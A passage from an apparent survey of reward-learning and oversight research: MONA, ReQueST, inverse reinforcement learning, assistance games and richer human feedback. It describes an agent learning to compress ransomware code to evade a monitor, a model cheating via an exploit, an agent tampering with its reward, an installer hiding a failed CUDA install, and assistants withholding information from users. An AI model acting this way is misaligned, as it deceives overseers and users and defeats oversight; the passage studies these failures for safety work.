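When an agent acts for hours, approving short steps takes a lot of the overseer's time. The failed search runs described earlier averaged 73 messages, so an overseer who spent one minute on each would need more than an hour per run. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors suggested letting a computer-using agent take perhaps a hundred clicks per step. He recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action. If she carelessly approved the wrong link on a restaurant's website, she would see the mistake and could approve going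 back. He expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful.

When Farquhar and colleagues published MONA in 2025, they advised against using it on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. But they warned that training an agent against a monitor can teach it to evade the monitor. In their example, an agent whose job is to make money tries to send ransomware, and a scanner catches the code. With ordinary training, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. With MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra approval, even if the overseer had never thought of that tactic.

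One critic doubted that developers need this research. He argued that they would switch to step-by-step feedback anyway once long-term training caused visible problems, and that the AI systems they first use to speed up safety research probably won't have hidden problems. One of the paper's authors replied that developers may see problems without realising that long-term training is the cause.

The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol gives some support to both. An exploit in an intermediate submission is useful mainly for what it makes possible later. METR caught it, but had more access to the model than most raters have.

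## Learning from behaviour and from invented trajectories

An overseer who approves each step can still miss a chip that was in the dish before the step began. She couldn't miss it in an invented trajectory described to her in full, because an invented trajectory contains nothing beyond its description. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), a training method built around questions about invented trajectories.

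### How ReQueST works

The method has three stages:

1. An agent takes random actions in a training environment, and engineers fit a *generative model* to the results. The model estimates how runs begin and what follows each action, so it can produce runs that never took place.
2. The software uses this model to invent trajectories, and a person labels each step good, unsafe or neutral. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and their average serves as the reward model.
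3. The finished agent uses both models to plan, choosing actions that should lead to the highest predicted reward.

In the second stage, the software looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

Here p(τ) is the probability the generative model assigns to the trajectory τ, J measures how useful a question about τ would be, and λ sets how realistic τ has to be. J has four versions. In one test, where an agent had to cross a square map to a goal without entering a trap, the four versions produced questions about different places.

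| The trajectory maximises | Purpose | Where the questions fell |
|---|---|---|
| disagreement among the networks | settle unclear cases | around the edges of the goal and the trap |
| predicted reward | find behaviour that the reward model overrates | first in a far corner, later inside the goal |
| predicted penalty | learn about dangers | inside the trap |
| difference from earlier questions | cover more kinds of behaviour | in the corners of the map |

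The questions that maximise predicted reward are meant to catch failures like the robot hand's. In the map test, the reward model had been trained on neutral steps on the way to the goal and good steps inside it, so it wrongly predicted that places beyond the goal were good too. The software's questions covered those places, and the "neutral" answers corrected the error before any agent could exploit it.

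The agent started far from the trap in training but near it in the test. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. The other methods, which collected feedback only on real runs, didn't learn to recognise any unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST also did better in a car-racing game, mostly because the other methods rarely collected feedback on cars leaving the road.

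The map test favoured ReQueST because real runs hardly ever reached the trap. When Reddy and colleagues tested the reward models from the original starting point, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. They had also written the model of the agent's movement by hand, and each invented trajectory was a single jump to any point on the map. Most importantly for the study of raters' mistakes, a program with access to the true reward took the place of the human rater in every test.

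### Human raters in a 3D world

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with people. Their agent moved around a simulated arena, which it saw through a low-resolution camera. It had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls and the agent could fall off the edge.

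Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, and the researchers trained a model on these runs to predict what the camera would show after each action. Contractors then spent another 10 hours watching invented videos and drawing a curve under each one to show how well the agent was doing at every moment.

The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. A conventional agent ate all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls, all by contractors who slipped while exploring. When the researchers removed the runs that contained falls and repeated the whole process, the final agent was about as safe.

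In another version, the distance between two red blocks determined a conventional agent's reward. The agent learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward high whether or not it ate any apples. Only the ReQueST agents could do the task. However, the researchers had told the contractors to mark any approach to a red block as bad. So the experiment shows that people can label invented videos well enough to train an agent, but not that they would have recognised the tampering themselves. Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that future systems may tamper in ways people can't recognise.

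### What an invented trajectory settles

On the map, an invented trajectory was a list of positions, so the person judging it had all the facts. In the 3D arena, it was a video, and the model that generated it, like the SmartVault's predictor, only had to predict what the camera would show. If engineers trained such a model on videos of the dinner table, it could generate any number of videos of a spotless table without determining whether the dishes in the cupboard were chipped.

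Developers can avoid this by inventing the facts first, so that they already know what happened, and then drawing a picture that shows those facts. For example, they could specify a chipped dish, show the rater a close-up and learn how much she dislikes the chip.

But even a robot that has the rater's values exactly right still has to predict when dishes will chip. The dinner-table rater values a cleared table at 5, or 1 if a dish gets chipped, and a table with one glass left behind at 3. If hurrying to clear everything chips a dish 60% of the time, hurrying is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, and the robot should leave the glass. If its model puts the chance at 10%, the robot will calculate that hurrying is worth 4.6, so it will hurry and chip dishes.

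Some dangers also come without warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. An agent can learn to avoid a cliff by exploring near it, but there is no intermediate state to learn from between holding the cup and dropping it. They suggest practising with plastic cups, in the hope that the model will generalise to porcelain ones.

### Inferring values from what people do

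Developers can observe how people pursue what they want instead of asking them to judge trajectories. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers the rewards that would make a person's behaviour sensible, and it is the usual candidate for ambitious value learning. Someone who wraps her dishes in newspaper before moving house shows that she wants them unbroken, and no AI system had a chance to fake that evidence.

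Her actions still depend on her beliefs. The essay *Data for IRL* gives the example of a person who takes a long route because she doesn't know about a shortcut. Suppose, for illustration, that each minute of driving lowers her reward by 0.1 and she chooses among the routes she knows by the usual formula with β = 1.

| Route to work | Minutes | True value | Times chosen in 100 mornings | Times she would choose it if she knew all three |
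|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 20 | −2 | 0 | 70.5 |
| River road | 30 | −3 | 88 | 26 |
| Motorway | 50 | −5 | 12 | 3.5 |

An IRL program that assumes she knows all three routes will infer that she never takes the fastest because she strongly dislikes something about it. Another hundred mornings of the same behaviour would only strengthen this inference. A self-driving car trained on the result would take the river road every morning and waste ten minutes of her time.

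If developers know that she has never heard of the shortcut, they can leave it out of her options. They can then infer from her other choices that 20 extra minutes make a trip worth 2 less to her, so the shortcut must be worth 1 more than the river road. They no longer need to know whether she can judge the car's driving, but they do need to know what she believed when she set out, which is the same information that a belief model of a rater has to supply.

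### Inferring beliefs and values together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to infer a person's values and beliefs from the same behaviour. Their program considers many possible people, each with a different combination of values, beliefs and weaknesses, and uses Bayes' rule to work out which ones would probably have acted as the observed person did.

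In one case, a woman takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café, past a closed noodle shop. If she thought the shop was open, she probably wanted noodles. If she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence of whether she wanted noodles, and she may have been avoiding the doughnut shop on the direct route because she knew it would tempt her. The program treats both explanations as possible, as did the people whom Evans and colleagues asked to explain such behaviour.

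Allowing for temptation can reverse the inferred preference. In another case, someone ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that he preferred the café, because he could have set out for it and given in when he got close to the doughnuts. A program that ignored temptation inferred that he preferred doughnuts.

Reporting several possible explanations is more accurate than giving a single wrong one, but it often leaves developers with no way to choose among them. New behaviour can help them choose. If a neighbour tells the commuter about the shortcut and she starts using it the next day, she has shown that she never disliked it. Most IRL methods can't use this evidence, because they assume that people follow a fixed rule. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) instead studies people who are still learning how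 their surroundings work.

The program also needs the right facts about the world. In another example from *Data for IRL*, someone walks to one corner of a room to fetch a key and then to another corner to open a chest. If the data doesn't record whether he has the key, a common IRL method infers that he values something along the way. A commenter on the essay was sceptical of IRL as a solution to alignment. The commenter thought one of the central obstacles to IRL was that people don't know some things the AI knows, and expected comparisons to work better.

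An AI system can also cause the false beliefs that it later learns from. Suppose the installer hides a failed CUDA installation, and its user keeps giving it new jobs because she believes the installation worked. Her behaviour looks like approval, although nobody asked her to rate anything.

### Learning from the state of the world

A robot may be able to learn something about what people value before it has watched anyone act. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a kitchen has been in use for years and none of its dishes are chipped, its owner has probably been careful with them.

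The paper's algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, works out which rewards would have led a person to act in ways that produced the present state. Suppose a careful owner has an 80% chance of keeping all her dishes intact for a year and a careless one has a 5% chance. Finding the dishes intact then multiplies the odds that the owner is careful by 16.

This method is most useful for avoiding side effects that people forget to mention. Nobody tells a robot not to break the dishes when it clears the table, but the robot can infer this from the unbroken dishes in the cupboard. Shah and colleagues used the method in small test environments to avoid side effects and to learn preferences that required the robot to act.

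However, the inference depends on how the state came about. If the owner was away all year, the intact dishes are not evidence of what she values. The hidden chip is worse because it can mislead. After the dinner-table robot puts the chipped dish back, the next robot finds a chipped dish that its owner has kept, and may conclude that she doesn't mind chips, when in fact she hasn't noticed the chip. It would then be mistaking the first robot's error for evidence about her values. It can correct for this only if it knows who chipped the dish or what she has seen.

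### Assistance games

The methods described so far first estimate a person's values and then act on the estimate. In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI assistant act together and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what that reward is, so the assistant has to help her while still learning what she wants.

This gives the assistant a reason to ask. Suppose a quick way of clearing the table is worth 5 if the owner doesn't mind chips and −3 if she does, a careful way is worth 3 in either case, and the assistant thinks the two cases are equally likely. Without asking, it should choose the careful way, since the quick one averages only 1. If a question takes time worth 0.5 to her, asking first and then choosing the better way is worth (5 + 3)/2 − 0.5 = 3.5, so the assistant should ask. This behaviour follows from the shared reward and doesn't have to be programmed separately.

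The assistant also gains nothing by merely looking good, since its reward is the true one. Even so, it should sometimes withhold information from her, which Emmons and colleagues call interference. They define an action as interfering with the person's observations if another action would have had the same effects and immediate reward but given her more information. They find three reasons for such actions, which we illustrate with small invented cases.

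The assistant may know something that it can communicate only through its actions. Suppose a user is choosing among three versions of a program, and only the assistant knows that one of them won't run on her computer. If the assistant can't send her a message, it can delete that version's page from the manual. She loses the page, but if she knows that the assistant deletes the pages of versions that won't run, she learns which version to avoid.

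This seems to contradict a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a single decision-maker worse off. Emmons and colleagues resolve this by looking at the assistant's whole policy. Deleting a page removes information about that version, but if the policy is to delete only the pages of versions that won't run, she can infer from a missing page that the version won't run. They prove that there is always a best solution in which the policy as a whole doesn't interfere.

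The assistant may also hide something to find out what she wants. Suppose she chooses a dishwasher programme each evening and thinks only about that evening. If she can see that there are no delicate glasses in the machine, she picks the fast programme however much she cares about such glasses. If the assistant hides the contents, she picks the gentle programme only if she cares about delicate glasses. The assistant can then learn her preference from her choice and use it on every later evening. It has no such reason to hide the contents if she can tell it her preferences.

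The third reason applies when people make random mistakes, as the usual formula assumes. Suppose option A is always better than option B, by 1 on half of all days and by 9 on the rest. With β = 1, a person who knows which kind of day it is picks B 27% of the time when the difference is 1. If the assistant hides the kind of day from her, she expects a difference of 5 every day and picks B less than 1% of the time. Her average loss falls from about 0.14 to 0.03.

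In another experiment with a simple model, interference let the assistant pass on what it knew but destroyed other useful information. The more information the assistant had that the person lacked, the stronger its incentive to interfere.

None of these assistants works against the user, so a missing record doesn't prove bad intent. But the first two reasons should matter little for an assistant that can write to its user, because it can say which version won't run and ask about the glasses. To accept the third, she has to let someone else decide what she is better off not knowing. Developers should therefore still treat hidden information in a real system as a warning, especially since they can't assume that the system shares anyone's goals. A rater who sees only a manual with a missing page can't tell whether removing the page helped or harmed the user.

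Assistance games don't remove the problem of false beliefs either. An assistant that watches the commuter has to allow that she may not know about the shortcut. But unlike an IRL program that only watches, it can tell her about the shortcut and see what she does.

### Asking for a reason

A comparison shows which run a person prefers but not why. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added a second question, the *feature query*, about what mattered most in the choice. People compared two runs of a simulated car and then picked from a list of seven features, such as the car's speed or its distance from other cars.

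The method treats a run's return as a weighted sum of its features. If two runs differ by Δᵢ in feature i, and wᵢ is how much the person cares about it, the probability that she names feature i is proportional to

exp(β|wᵢΔᵢ|).

Ten people answered 20 questions with feature queries and 20 without. The researchers trained a car on each set of answers, and in new situations participants preferred the car trained with feature queries 74% of the time. In a pilot study, people also compared runs more consistently when they had to name a feature. The estimated β rose from 1.6 to 5.65, which would raise the chance of a correct choice between runs that differ by 0.5 from 69% to 94%. Part of this gain may come from easier questions, since the software chose pairs of runs that differed in only a few features.

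A fixed list leaves out anything its designers didn't think of. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, let people answer in their own words. A person watches one run and types how it should change, for example "move farther from the stove".

To use such a sentence, the researchers trained one network to turn each run into a list of numbers and another to do the same for sentences. They trained both on pairs of runs, each with a sentence describing the difference. If the second run was farther from the stove, training made the difference between the two runs' numbers line up with the numbers for "move farther from the stove". When a person watches a run and asks for a change, adding her sentence's numbers to the run's numbers gives an imaginary run with that change. The reward model learns to score this imaginary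 run above the original and above imaginary runs with changes she could have requested but didn't.

Ten people used this method and ordinary comparisons to teach a robot arm to take a spoon from a wall without passing over a pan. They gave the language method 23.9% higher scores on average and spent 11.3% less time per question with it, including typing. Nine people found it time-efficient, compared with one for ordinary comparisons, but more people found comparisons convenient (eight, compared with six for the language method). The method works only with feedback about objects in its training data. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) later had the software choose the runs predicted to be most informative, which raised people's scores by 8.31% on average compared with random runs.

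Neither experiment tested whether a rater's stated reason exposes a mistaken belief, but the robot hand example shows how it could. A rater who says she chose a run "because it's holding the ball" has stated her mistaken belief, and anyone with access to the simulator can check it.

The feature-query formula would not detect this. If neither run contains a grasp, the difference in grip is zero, so her answer gives the reward model no information about how much she values grip. The model would treat her answer as a mistake and lower its estimate of how much she cares about the other features. Developers would have to add a rule that flags any reason that contradicts the record, and the record would have to show whether the fingers touched the ball.

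Requests for changes reveal less, since a rater can give good advice, such as "move farther from the stove", while being wrong about everything else in the run. When the dinner-table rater explains why she preferred the run with the hidden chip, she will probably say, correctly, that the robot cleared the whole table, which gives nobody a reason to open the cupboard.
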